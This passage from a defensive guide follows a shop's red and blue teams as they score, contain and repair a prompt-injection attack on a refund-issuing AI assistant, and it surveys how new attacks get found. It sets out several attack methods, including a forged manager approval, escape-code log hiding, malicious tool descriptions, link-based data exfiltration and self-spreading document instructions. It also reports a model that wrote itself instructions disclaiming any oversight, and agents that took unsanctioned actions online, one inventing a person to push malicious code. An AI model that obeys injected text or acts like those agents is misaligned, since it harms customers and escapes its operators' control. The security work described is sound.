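The refund attack requires a customer account and does limited damage. An OWASP worked example with the same CVSS ratings scores 5.3, which is medium. The engineer gives the assistant full marks for autonomy, control by natural language and lasting memory. She gives half marks for its tools, use of context, variability and incomplete logs, and none for the other three factors. The marks add up to an *F* of 5, so the score is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 7.6, which is high.

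The score may not help much in deciding what to repair first. In OWASP's ten examples, the CVSS scores range from low to critical, but AIVSS rates every one high or critical. The result also depends heavily on the assessor. If an employee had to approve every refund, the autonomy factor would fall to 0 and the score to 7.1, which is still high. An assessor who also counted the approval as a partial defence would get 5.9, which is medium. OWASP advises readers to compare the severity bands rather than the decimals and never to average scores. The finance manager would probably learn more from reading about the ten e-mails and the free coffee machine than from the score.

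### Containing it and finding the cause

The quickest safe measure is to remove the assistant's access to refunds in the payment system. The assistant can still answer questions and draft refunds for employees to pay. If the system prompt merely banned refunds, the model would still be able to issue them.

The engineers then search the logs for earlier refunds to customers who claimed no damage, since a thief may have found the flaw before the tester did. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) gives a procedure for security staff who know little about generative AI. OWASP based it on NIST's cycle for ordinary incidents, in which eradication and recovery follow containment. In the shop, eradication includes deleting the false approval from any case summary that repeats it. The engineers should first save a copy as evidence.

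The blue team's record of the root cause should include the payment system as well as prompt injection. The model treated a stranger's text as the shop's, and nobody can fully prevent that. But the payment system also paid out €90 after checking only that the amount was below €100. The manager's approval existed only in the thief's e-mail, and the shop can make the payment system require better evidence of approval.

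### Comparing the repairs

The shop can choose from many fixes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 41 papers on defences against prompt injection alone. The table compares the main kinds of defence for this finding.

| Repair | This e-mail | Other wordings | If the model is fooled anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Probably stops it | Stops some | Full loss |
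| Train the model | Probably stops it | Stops many, but fewer adaptive attacks | Full loss |
| Filter incoming e-mail | Stops it if the filter recognises it | Stops some | Full loss |
| Pay only after a returned parcel or a recorded loss | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | No refund without that record |
| Cap the assistant's refunds per day | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop them | Loss up to the cap |
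| Require an employee's approval | Usually stops the payment | Usually stops the payment | Loss only if the employee misses it |

The easiest fix is to change the prompt. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes two example prompts. One puts the real task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else and repeats a reminder whenever new text arrives. The other marks where outside text begins and ends and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The second prompt suits the help-page posts better than the e-mail, because the e-mail also contains the customer's request, which the assistant is supposed to act on.

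Another defence in *INFUSE* has a model rewrite incoming text as neutral, factual information. This should remove explicit commands. But "a manager has approved this refund" already reads like a neutral fact, so the rewritten e-mail might still contain it.

The shop can't train the model it rents, but it can ask suppliers how they trained their models. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* describes two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that teach a model to ignore injected instructions. Attackers who adapt their text can still get past this training, even if they see only the model's outputs.

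The blue team can also reduce permissions. The payment system could refuse a refund unless the warehouse had scanned the returned parcel or the courier had recorded it as lost. The thief can't write to those records, so the wording of his e-mail wouldn't matter. But an honest customer with a cracked kettle would have to post it back and wait. A cap of €200 a day on refunds would be less trouble for her and would limit the loss even from a technique nobody has thought of.

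If the assistant issues 40 refunds a day and an employee spends two minutes on each, approval takes 80 minutes a day. The employee has to see the original e-mail and the order record, because the assistant's summary may repeat the false approval. Even then, an employee who has approved 39 legitimate refunds may not read the fortieth carefully.

A larger redesign would split the assistant in two. In the Dual LLM pattern, which *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* also describes, one model processes outside text and a separate, privileged model chooses the actions. In the shop, the first model could fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and the second would receive only the form. A thief could still get the first model to choose "damaged", but he could do the same by lying. However, some unusual requests won't fit the form.

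For this finding, the shop might require a returned parcel or a recorded loss for refunds above €20 and limit smaller refunds to a total of €200 a day. It can also change the prompt, but it shouldn't rely on that change.

### The retest and the regression test

The engineer can test the new payment rule without the model. She sends the payment system a request for €90 with no returned parcel, then tries amounts just above and below €20. The rule is ordinary code that gives the same result every time, so a few requests are enough. Testing a change to the prompt would again take about 300 attempts for each wording, because the model's output varies.

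The red team should know about the repair and try to get round it. One tester might ask for five refunds of €18 on the same coffee machine, each small enough to avoid the rule. If that works, the payment system has to add up the refunds on each order. Somebody should also send honest claims to check whether the repair has made the assistant refuse them.

The retest should record both how often the model calls the refund tool and how often the shop pays a refund. After the repair, the model might still call the tool in 12 of 100 attempts while the payment system pays none of them. A manager who later wants to relax the payment system's rule can then see that it blocked 12 refunds in the retest.

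The shop then turns the attack into a regression test, which it repeats to check that the old flaw hasn't returned. The test contains the original e-mail, the five rewordings and the expected result in the payment log. The shop should run it every week and after every change to the prompt, tools, memory or model. The weekly run is needed because the supplier may change the model without much notice. Any payment is a failure. The number of attempted refund calls is harder to interpret, since a rise from 1 in 20 one week to 3 in 20 the next could easily be chance, so the engineer should look at several weeks together. She should also ask the red team for new wordings from time to time, or the test will eventually cover only attacks that every model detects.

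### Why most alarms are false

A filter can also warn staff about an attack in progress, but its warnings are hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose a large retailer receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 20 are attacks. If its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, staff will get about 1,000 false warnings a day and 19 real ones.

- True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
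- False alarms: 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 54 is real. If staff spend three minutes on each alarm, reviewing them takes 51 hours a day. If the filter blocks messages instead of flagging them, about 1,000 honest customers a day get no answer. Catching every attack would add only one true alarm a day. To make half the alarms real, the retailer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.02%, one fiftieth of its current level.

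With 500 e-mails a day and the same share of attacks, the shop would get five false alarms a day and a real one about every ten days. An employee who has dismissed fifty false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

The retailer can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when a flagged message also leads to a refund call. If 4% of messages lead to a refund call, and the rate is the same for flagged honest messages, about 40 false alarms a day would remain. The alarm would still catch every flagged attack that reached the refund tool. In practice the reduction may be smaller, because a filter may be more likely to flag messages that ask for money. This alarm would also miss attacks that don't use the refund tool, such as those that send customers to a false payment page. The 95% is also optimistic, since the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested did much worse against attackers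 who adapted to them.

### What the logs must contain

The false refund looks normal in the payment system because the assistant has permission to pay, the order is real and the amount is below the limit. Only the e-mail shows what went wrong, so the log has to connect that e-mail to the payment.

OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the date, time, user, input, output, system behaviour and model version. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds the user's role, how the user logged in, the device or network address where possible, and an identifier linking events in the same session. For tool calls, OWASP's AIVSS document mentions the time, tool, parameters, purpose and agent. The recorded purpose needs some caution because, if the model writes it, it may be false. For example, the model may record that a manager approved a refund when no manager did.

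The shop should give each request a number and log it with the e-mail, the retrieved help pages, the refund call, the payment, the reply and the case summary. When the assistant reads that summary a month later, the new log entry should include the old number, so that an engineer can trace a refund in November to an e-mail in October.

Such logs contain customers' addresses and complaints. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends restricting access to them and masking sensitive data. But if an attack puts a customer's address into a picture link, masking every address could remove the evidence. The shop could replace each address with its own code, used throughout the log, so an investigator can still see where the address went.

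### Purple teaming, one attack at a time

The red and blue teams can test the logs and alarms together. The tester says what she is about to do, carries out one attack and then looks at the screens with the engineer. They check whether the log recorded it, whether an alarm went off and whether the person who received the alarm knew what to do. They repair any gap and repeat the attack before starting another. A session in the shop might go like this:

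| Attack | In the log? | Alarm? | Change before the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval in an e-mail | Yes | No | Raise an alarm when a refund call follows an e-mail that claims no damage or loss |
| Five refunds of €18 on one order | Yes, as unrelated requests | No | Add up refunds by order |
| False approval in a case summary | Summary only | No | Record which e-mail the summary came from |
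| False payment link in a reply | Yes | No; a customer would have to complain | Check every link before the reply leaves |

The tester should change the wording for the repeat. Otherwise the engineer may have built an alarm that recognises only one e-mail.

### Measuring the blue team

Managers usually want figures that show whether the defence is improving. These are common ones, and all of them can mislead.

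| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the attacker's first action until someone recognises the attack | It leaves out attacks that nobody detects |
| Time to contain | From recognition until the attack can do no more harm | The team may stop the clock after blocking one sender, who then writes from another address |
| Detection rate | Attacks detected, divided by attacks carried out | Outside an exercise, nobody knows how many there were |
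| Alarm precision | True alarms, divided by all alarms | It can rise because the filter has become less sensitive and misses more |
| Findings closed | Findings that the team marks as repaired | Blocking one phrase counts as much as changing the payment rule |

Suppose the red team carries out ten attacks and the blue team detects four, each after ten minutes. The average time to detect is ten minutes, although six attacks went unnoticed. The shop then improves its logs and discovers a fifth attack, which had been running for 40 days. The average rises to eight days, even though the defence has improved. Reporting the median and the number of undetected attacks would avoid most of this confusion.

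An engineer could also keep the time to contain very short by switching off the assistant at every alarm. With five false alarms a day, customers would rarely get an answer, so the shop should count the hours of lost service too.

According to research cited by Ren and colleagues, organisations tend to focus on following the process when results are hard to evaluate, and red teaming can become a formality. This helps to explain why closed findings are such a tempting measure. The share of closed findings that stay closed after the red team attacks again would be harder to improve without fixing the underlying problems.

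### Building so that a fooled model breaks nothing important

Requiring a returned parcel follows the main advice of OWASP's 2026 list. The project leaders, quoted by Help Net Security, want developers to build systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". According to Infosecurity Magazine, this means limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

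Constantin summarises the measures that Steve Wilson, the list's founder, recommends. In the shop, the assistant could read order records but not change them, and it would have only the rights of the customer who wrote in, so it couldn't open a stranger's order. A separate program would check every action before it took effect, and an employee would approve anything hard to reverse. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that an agent's credentials should also expire quickly. If a fooled agent can reach one record instead of a whole database, he said, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent runs.

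Permissions can't prevent every harm, because a reply to a customer can do damage without using any tool. The shop can check that every link in a reply leads to its own site, which would block links to the false payment page. It's much harder to write a program that recognises every false promise or piece of dangerous cleaning advice. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C suggests that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

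One objection is that an assistant with fewer powers is less useful. The Record, a security news site, reports that one proposed defence would, by its author's own account, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The shop's customers might also wait a week for a refund that used to take a minute.

Larry Maccherone goes further and wants agents to have enough freedom to repair themselves, and companies to learn from failures instead of adding approvals. He told ReversingLabs that he accepts OWASP's principle, but that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because, unlike ordinary software, which stays the same after review, an agent produces new behaviour each time it runs.

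Permissions don't depend on predicting what an agent will do, though he is right that reviewers can't predict everything and that approvals wear people down. As Hayes says, permissions can be fixed even though the model's behaviour isn't, so the €100 limit works whatever the model writes. Learning from failures also suits some losses better than others. The shop can afford to lose €18 and improve its rules the next day, but it can't undo the theft of a customer's address.

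Self-repair doesn't require unlimited powers. An agent could search the logs, find the false refund and test a new payment rule on a copy of the system, and an engineer could then decide whether to put the rule into the live system. This would be slower than letting the agent change the live rules itself, but safer, because the agent would be reading the same hostile e-mails as the assistant, and one of them might lead it to remove the limit on refunds.

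## Finding attacks that no list describes

The shop now has a payment rule that stops the false approval and a weekly test that shows whether the flaw has come back. Both deal with an attack somebody has already tried. A thief may use a new attack that neither OWASP's list nor the shop's tests cover.

### New wordings, new techniques and new failures

The least novel kind of attack rewords a known technique. The false notice in the e-mail could name a courier instead of a manager, or the thief could write it in Portuguese. The attack still relies on posing as someone with authority, so the payment rule stops it.

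A new technique within an existing category is harder to anticipate. Engineers often read logs in a terminal, a text window that responds to hidden codes called escape sequences. These can change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. If a thief's e-mail makes the assistant write such codes into its log, the terminal may hide the line that records the thief's refund. This attack is a form of improper output handling, but a tester who had tried only picture links in that category would have missed it.

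Some failures fit no OWASP category. Suppose a prankster sends the shop 5,000 e-mails with a stranger's address forged as the sender. The assistant answers each one, filling the stranger's inbox. The attack involves no injected instructions or leaked data, and the assistant works as intended. The nearest category is unbounded consumption, but that covers the shop's bill rather than the harm to the stranger. At 5 cents each, the replies cost the shop €250, and it may notice the attack only when e-mail providers start treating it as a spammer.

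Real cases are harder to find, partly because the categories are so broad. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes two candidates from 2026. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. Willison first filed this under prompt injection. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed an instruction from the website, and Willison agreed that it was more of a "confused environment attack". The attack might still fit under supply chain, or under unexpected code execution in OWASP's agentic list.

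The other case had no attacker. OpenAI reported that a model in training had summarised its own work so that it could continue, and had added instructions to itself that it answered to no company or government. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards. The closest entry is probably "rogue agents" in the agentic list. The shop's assistant also writes summaries that it reads later, so its testers should check what it adds to them, even when no hostile e-mail has come in.

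It matters more to the testers whether anything in their plan would have found these attacks than whether the attacks count as new failures or new techniques, which is debatable.

### Whether a broad category is enough

In 2026 OWASP widened its categories to cover newer techniques, including instructions hidden in images or sound, instructions that persist in memory, and automatically loaded links. The categories also now include fine-tuning subversion (the misuse of a model's further training), according to Help Net Security, and output sent to terminals, according to Invicti. A defender of the list could argue that it had covered all five techniques from the start, since each fitted an existing category.

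The attack on terminals does fit the OWASP list's output category, which every edition has had, because a terminal is software that uses a model's output. But people can classify an attack correctly after seeing it without having had a reason to test for it. If the category had led testers to the attack, tests for it would tend to appear before anyone reported it.

Three attacks have dates that allow a rough check. One is the leak through automatically loaded pictures, which EchoLeak also used. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) cites reports of it from 2023. Release notes collected by the software security company Safety CLI show that garak added a test for it in version 0.9.post3, which the package index piwheels dates to 29 June 2023. If the reports came before the test, at most six months separated them.

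The delay was shorter still for terminal escape sequences. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a late 2024 post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, credits Leon Derczynski, who also develops garak, with describing the problem a week earlier. Safety CLI's notes for garak 0.10.0, released on 31 October 2024, list no terminal test, so the test probably arrived with the next version, on 19 December.

The last attack uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to a model. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads, and a malicious developer can hide instructions in it. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, refers to the company's earlier posts on such descriptions, so the attack was public by 29 April 2025. OWASP published its 2026 LLM list more than 15 months later, on 3 August 2026.

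| Attack | First public report | First test in garak | Change in OWASP's lists | Delay from report to list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that leak data when a program loads them | First half of 2023 | 29 June 2023 | August 2026 | 37 to 43 months |
| Terminal escape sequences | Late 2024 | Probably 19 December 2024 | August 2026 | About 20 months |
| Malicious tool descriptions | By 29 April 2025 | Unclear | December 2025 (agentic list) or August 2026 | At least 7 or 15 months |

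The last row gives the dates of the first editions that could have included the attack. A malicious tool would fit the agentic list's supply-chain entry, and Invicti mentions MCP connections when it discusses prompt injection in 2026, but neither fact shows that OWASP's text describes this attack. The other two rows rely on Invicti's account of what the 2026 entry "now explicitly covers". Earlier editions may have mentioned data-leaking pictures elsewhere, for instance in an example under prompt injection.

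With those reservations, garak tested for the pictures about three years before the output category explicitly covered them, and for terminal attacks about a year and a half before. Its developers don't seem to have got the idea for the terminal test from the list. In Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests*, the request for the test bears the name of STÖK, a hacker who had given a talk on terminal attacks against people reading logs. Rehberger's post cites the same talk as an inspiration. Research on terminal attacks goes back decades, and MITRE describes the weakness in CWE. People who had worked in that field already knew the technique, and the only new part was that a language model could produce the codes.

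These three attacks were chosen because their dates were recorded, and they are too few to support a general rule. But they show that a category can exist for a long time before its text covers a particular attack. Some delay is unavoidable in a list published every year or two, and a company that updates its tests only when OWASP publishes a new edition adds its own delay to the list's.

### How a shared list narrows the search

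A list also affects where people look. According to Safety CLI, garak users have been able to choose tests by OWASP tag since version 0.9.0.10, released in December 2023. They then get only the tests with that tag. In garak's documentation, the main terminal tests have the tags llm01, llm02 and llm05, so someone who chose llm10, the 2026 number for improper output handling, would not get them.

Limited budgets can narrow the search further. One open proposal for garak listed on Ecosyste.ms would run tests in order of their expected success rate, and another would stop a run when the budget is spent. Each is sensible, since running hundreds of tests that almost never succeed wastes money. Together, they would cause unusual tests to run last, and often not at all.

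Defences then adapt to the same tests. 0DIN's *Probes* offers packs that add newly disclosed jailbreaks to scanners such as garak, so many teams can try an attack soon after its disclosure. But model developers can also train on the packs. If they do, a low score is as hard to interpret as one on any familiar benchmark.

The most serious effect of a shared list is that teams miss the same flaws. Suppose five teams test similar assistants, each in its own way, and each has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw. The probability that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or 17%. If they all follow a list that leaves the flaw out, each may have only a 2% chance of finding it, and the probability that all five miss it rises to 90%. Five clean reports would then look like strong evidence that the flaw is absent, but they would be little better than one.

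Two teams can share blind spots even if they use different lists. Majumdar and colleagues, citing other researchers, report that most testing is in English and that most AI experts don't consider attacks by insiders. In the shop, both teams could overlook a support employee who types false approvals into the console for a friend.

A shared list is still valuable. Rehberger found pictures that leaked data in 11 products, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and Discord, and most of the companies behind them had large security departments. After OpenAI introduced a fix, its mobile apps still lacked it, as did the macOS app released in 2024. The attack was already known by then, and a minimum standard for every new app would have caught the missing fix. Small companies without a security department need such a standard more than OpenAI does.

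A common name also helps a test to spread. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, has its own terminal test and credits Derczynski and the garak team with the discovery. Shared tests also make it possible to compare results, which two teams that had each invented their own test could not do. In one garak test for raw escape codes, AVID (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 52 of 58 attempts, and a separate AVID (2026) record gives 46 of 58 for Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct, though the difference could be due to chance.

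The shop can keep most of these benefits by first running the listed tests at low cost, then giving its best testers time to look for attacks that aren't on the list.

### Estimating what two teams have missed

The shop can also roughly estimate how many flaws its testers have missed by asking two teams to test the same copy of the assistant without talking to each other. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, including 5 that the first team also found.

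The first team found 5 of the second team's 15, which is a third. If the second team's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws there are, the first team has found about a third of the total. Its 20 flaws then imply a total of 60. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each team found and *m* is the number in common. Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

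The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Teams that work from the same list do not search independently. In the right-hand column below, only 30 of the 60 flaws are of kinds the list describes, and both teams look only for those.

| | Independent teams | Teams using the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the assistant | 60 | 60 |
| Flaws the teams could find | 60 | 30 |
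| Found by each team | 20 and 15 | 20 and 15 |
| Expected number in common | 5 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 30 |
| Different flaws known | 30 | 25 |
| Flaws that seem to remain | 30 | 5 |
| Flaws that do remain | 30 | 35 |

The teams with the list would miss 35 flaws, most of kinds that neither team was looking for. They would tell the shop that they had found 25 of about 30 flaws, and the owner would reasonably conclude that the work was nearly done. The estimate of 30 is about right for the part of the system that the list describes, but it leaves out the rest.

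Easy flaws also lower the estimate, because both teams find them and the overlap grows. Dividing up the work raises it. If one team tests only e-mail and the other only help-page posts, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula gives no estimate. Luck also matters when the numbers are this small. With 3 flaws in common instead of 5, the estimate would be 100, and with 8 it would be about 38.

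The shop could make the teams more independent by giving the list to one and asking the other to work without it. The teams would also have to agree on when two findings count as the same flaw, preferably before they see each other's results.

### The chance that the next finding is new

The shop can make another estimate from a single team's records. Suppose its testers group their 60 findings by kind, and 9 kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next finding will be of a new kind is 9 divided by 60, or 15%.

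Nine of the 60 findings are of a kind that appears only once, so each of them would have looked new if it had come last. The next finding should therefore have about a 9 in 60 chance of being new.

The shop can use this estimate to decide whether to pay for more of the same testing. With a 15% chance that the next finding is of a new kind, collecting another 20 is probably worth a few days' work. If only one kind had appeared exactly once, that chance would be below 2%, and the shop would do better to change its method.

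The estimate depends on what the testers count as a kind. If every wording is its own kind, almost every finding is new. If the kinds are OWASP's ten categories and the testers have found several examples of each, the estimate is zero, even if they have never tried an attack through a terminal. Grouping by technique and entry point is a reasonable compromise. The estimate also requires a record of repeated findings, which many testers don't keep. If they write down only the first example of each kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%.

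The 15% applies to the next finding by the same testers working in the same way, but an attacker may search differently. It also doesn't measure how harmful that next finding would be.

### Failures of the wider system

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook how it interacts with people, tools and the organisation around it. They consider this a larger gap than the techniques missing from the list. They call tests of the model "micro-level" and also want "macro-level" red teaming, which follows a system through inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

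Few testers would think to check what happens when an assistant is retired. Suppose the shop replaces its assistant in two years. Customers will keep writing to the old address, and somebody has to decide what happens to those messages. The backups will still contain case summaries with names and addresses. Testers would find neither problem by sending prompts to the model.

Majumdar and colleagues also ask testers to consider second-order effects, meaning what people do differently because the system exists. Customers might learn from one another which complaints get a quick refund. Employees who have read hundreds of accurate case summaries might stop opening the original e-mails. The shop could then lose more money every month even if the model's answers stayed the same.

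The paper presents an argument without experiments, but some known cases support it. EchoLeak required a chain of failures, several of them outside the model, and Microsoft's testers reached internal resources through old video software. These cases show that model tests can miss serious flaws, but not how often. Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not transfer well to probabilistic systems.

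The proposal is very broad. A red team that has to question every stage from the first idea to the last backup will never finish, so a team with 60 hours for open-ended testing has to choose where to start.

### Starting from what the system can do

One way to choose what to test is to start with what the assistant can do and consult the catalogue later. The assistant can pay money, send replies, write to a customer's file and run searches. For each action, the team asks who would be harmed if it happened to the wrong person, at the wrong moment or 5,000 times. Asking this about replies leads to the forged-sender attack, in which the assistant sends 5,000 replies to the wrong person. A tester could find that attack this way in ten minutes without knowing anything about language models.

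Majumdar and colleagues similarly recommend that, at the start of a project, the people responsible say what the system must never do. The shop's owner might say that no customer may learn another's address. The team then works backwards through every way an address could leave the shop, including picture links, search results and delivery labels.

A flaw that Willison reported in July 2026 shows why it is useful to start from effects. Anthropic's Claude can fetch web pages, and an attacker might try to make it put private data into the address of a page he controls. Anthropic therefore limited Claude to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links encoded the information, and he obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has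 since fixed the flaw.

The rule blocked the known technique of building an address out of private data. A team starting from the effect would have noticed that the site's owner learns something from every page request, even when he wrote the address himself. Paul may have found the flaw in some other way, and one case can't show that this method works better than a list, but trying it takes very little effort.

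The same approach applies to model output that is fed back in as input. Willison describes research on the encrypted records of a model's reasoning that AI companies return to their customers. The researchers fed records from a strong model into a weaker one made by the same company and got the weaker one to reveal the text. They also found that models were much more likely to follow instructions in these records. A test plan that listed only text from outsiders as entry points would have missed the records, because the model wrote them. The companies acknowledged the report, and the attacks later stopped working.

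### Experts without a script

The best recent evidence for giving experts time to test freely comes from Claude Code, whose "auto mode" uses a classifier to decide whether the agent may run a command. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it in July 2026 with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the success rate for scenarios like those was probably below about 0.4%.

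Rehberger's archive attack came a few weeks later, and he claims that it works 80% of the time. The two results are compatible because the evaluation covered indirect injections and his attack doesn't use one. Adding similar injection scenarios to the evaluation would probably not have revealed the attack.

He also saw a fault that no injection test would have checked for. In a few runs, the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier that had allowed the attack blocked the attempt. The shop could check whether its own defences might also block a repair, for instance whether the daily cap on refunds would stop an employee from paying back customers after a mistake.

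The 80% is Rehberger's own figure, and few testers have his experience, but the shop can still copy the conditions. One of its hired testers could spend the first two days working toward a goal, with no set technique and without reading OWASP's list. If she keeps notes of what she tried, she can compare them with the list afterwards and also serve as the second, more independent team that the overlap estimate needs.

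### Bounties and crowds

A varied crowd of attackers can still fail to find an attack that works. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his e-mail assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and Willison reports that nobody succeeded.

The secret stayed safe, but the challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees, and Google suspended his account because so many e-mails were arriving. Participants didn't have to fool the assistant to cause these problems. A shop that lost its e-mail account for a day would lose that day's customer messages, so the suspension may matter more to it than the secret.

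How a company pays also affects what people look for. If every valid finding earns the same amount, the quickest way to make money is to reword a known attack. The shop could pay little for a new wording and much more for the first example of a new technique or effect. It would also need a clear rule for duplicates. Anthropic paid Paul nothing for his link attack, saying it had already found the flaw. That may well be true, but an outsider can't check it, and the next researcher may decide not to bother.

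### Programs that search for variety

An automated search that looks only for success tends to find one weakness and then produce many variations of the same attack. Rainbow Teaming, a method that Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to avoid this. It keeps a grid of attacks, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a cell, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if another model judges that it works better. To improve the whole grid, the program has to find an effective attack for every combination of harm and style. The researchers reported success rates above 90% on the models they tested.

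*RainbowPlus* (2025), one of its successors, keeps many prompts in each cell instead of one. Against one model it produced more than 10,000 distinct prompts, compared with 100 for the older method. This adds many new wordings but probably far fewer new kinds of attack, because people choose the grid's rows and columns before the search starts and the program can only fill those cells. If nobody includes a column for help-page posts, the program will never write such a post. For the shop, such a program would be most useful after a human tester has found a new technique and wants to know how many variations work.

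Agents are less confined. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute ran agents on two cyber-security challenges with internet access and the model developers' cyber filters switched off. The institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 runs, according to its report, which Willison quotes. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

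While trying to solve a task, those agents found routes that the people running it had not intended, even though nobody had rewarded them for variety. A red team wants this kind of search, but only on the isolated copy of the assistant.

### Learning from other people's incidents

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI published six such reports together, drawn from watching models at work. One described the model that wrote instructions to itself, a failure that a test plan based on attackers would not have covered.

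A known technique can have new effects in an AI application. In July 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft Word by Håkon Måløy. Hidden instructions in one document make the Copilot assistant copy them into the next document it helps to write, and they can spread from there. Hiding text in documents was an old technique, but the copying was new, and a tester who checked only whether an injection affected the current document would have missed it. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication and still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

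The shop doesn't use Copilot, but it can check its own system for the same behavior. Its assistant writes case summaries and later reads them to write new ones. An instruction in an e-mail could therefore pass from summary to summary long after the shop had deleted the e-mail, and removing the instruction from only the first summary would leave it in the others.

Companies have to share reports before anyone can use them like this. Majumdar and colleagues support a scheme in which coordination centres would receive reports in a standard form and tag them by model and type of harm. A developer could subscribe to its own model's tag, and a government agency to the tag for cyber-security. The shop could subscribe to the tag for the model it rents and hear about a flaw before the next edition of any list. Each relevant report would then add a test to the shop's matrix. The forged-sender attack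 would also need its own row, because none of the ten categories covers it.
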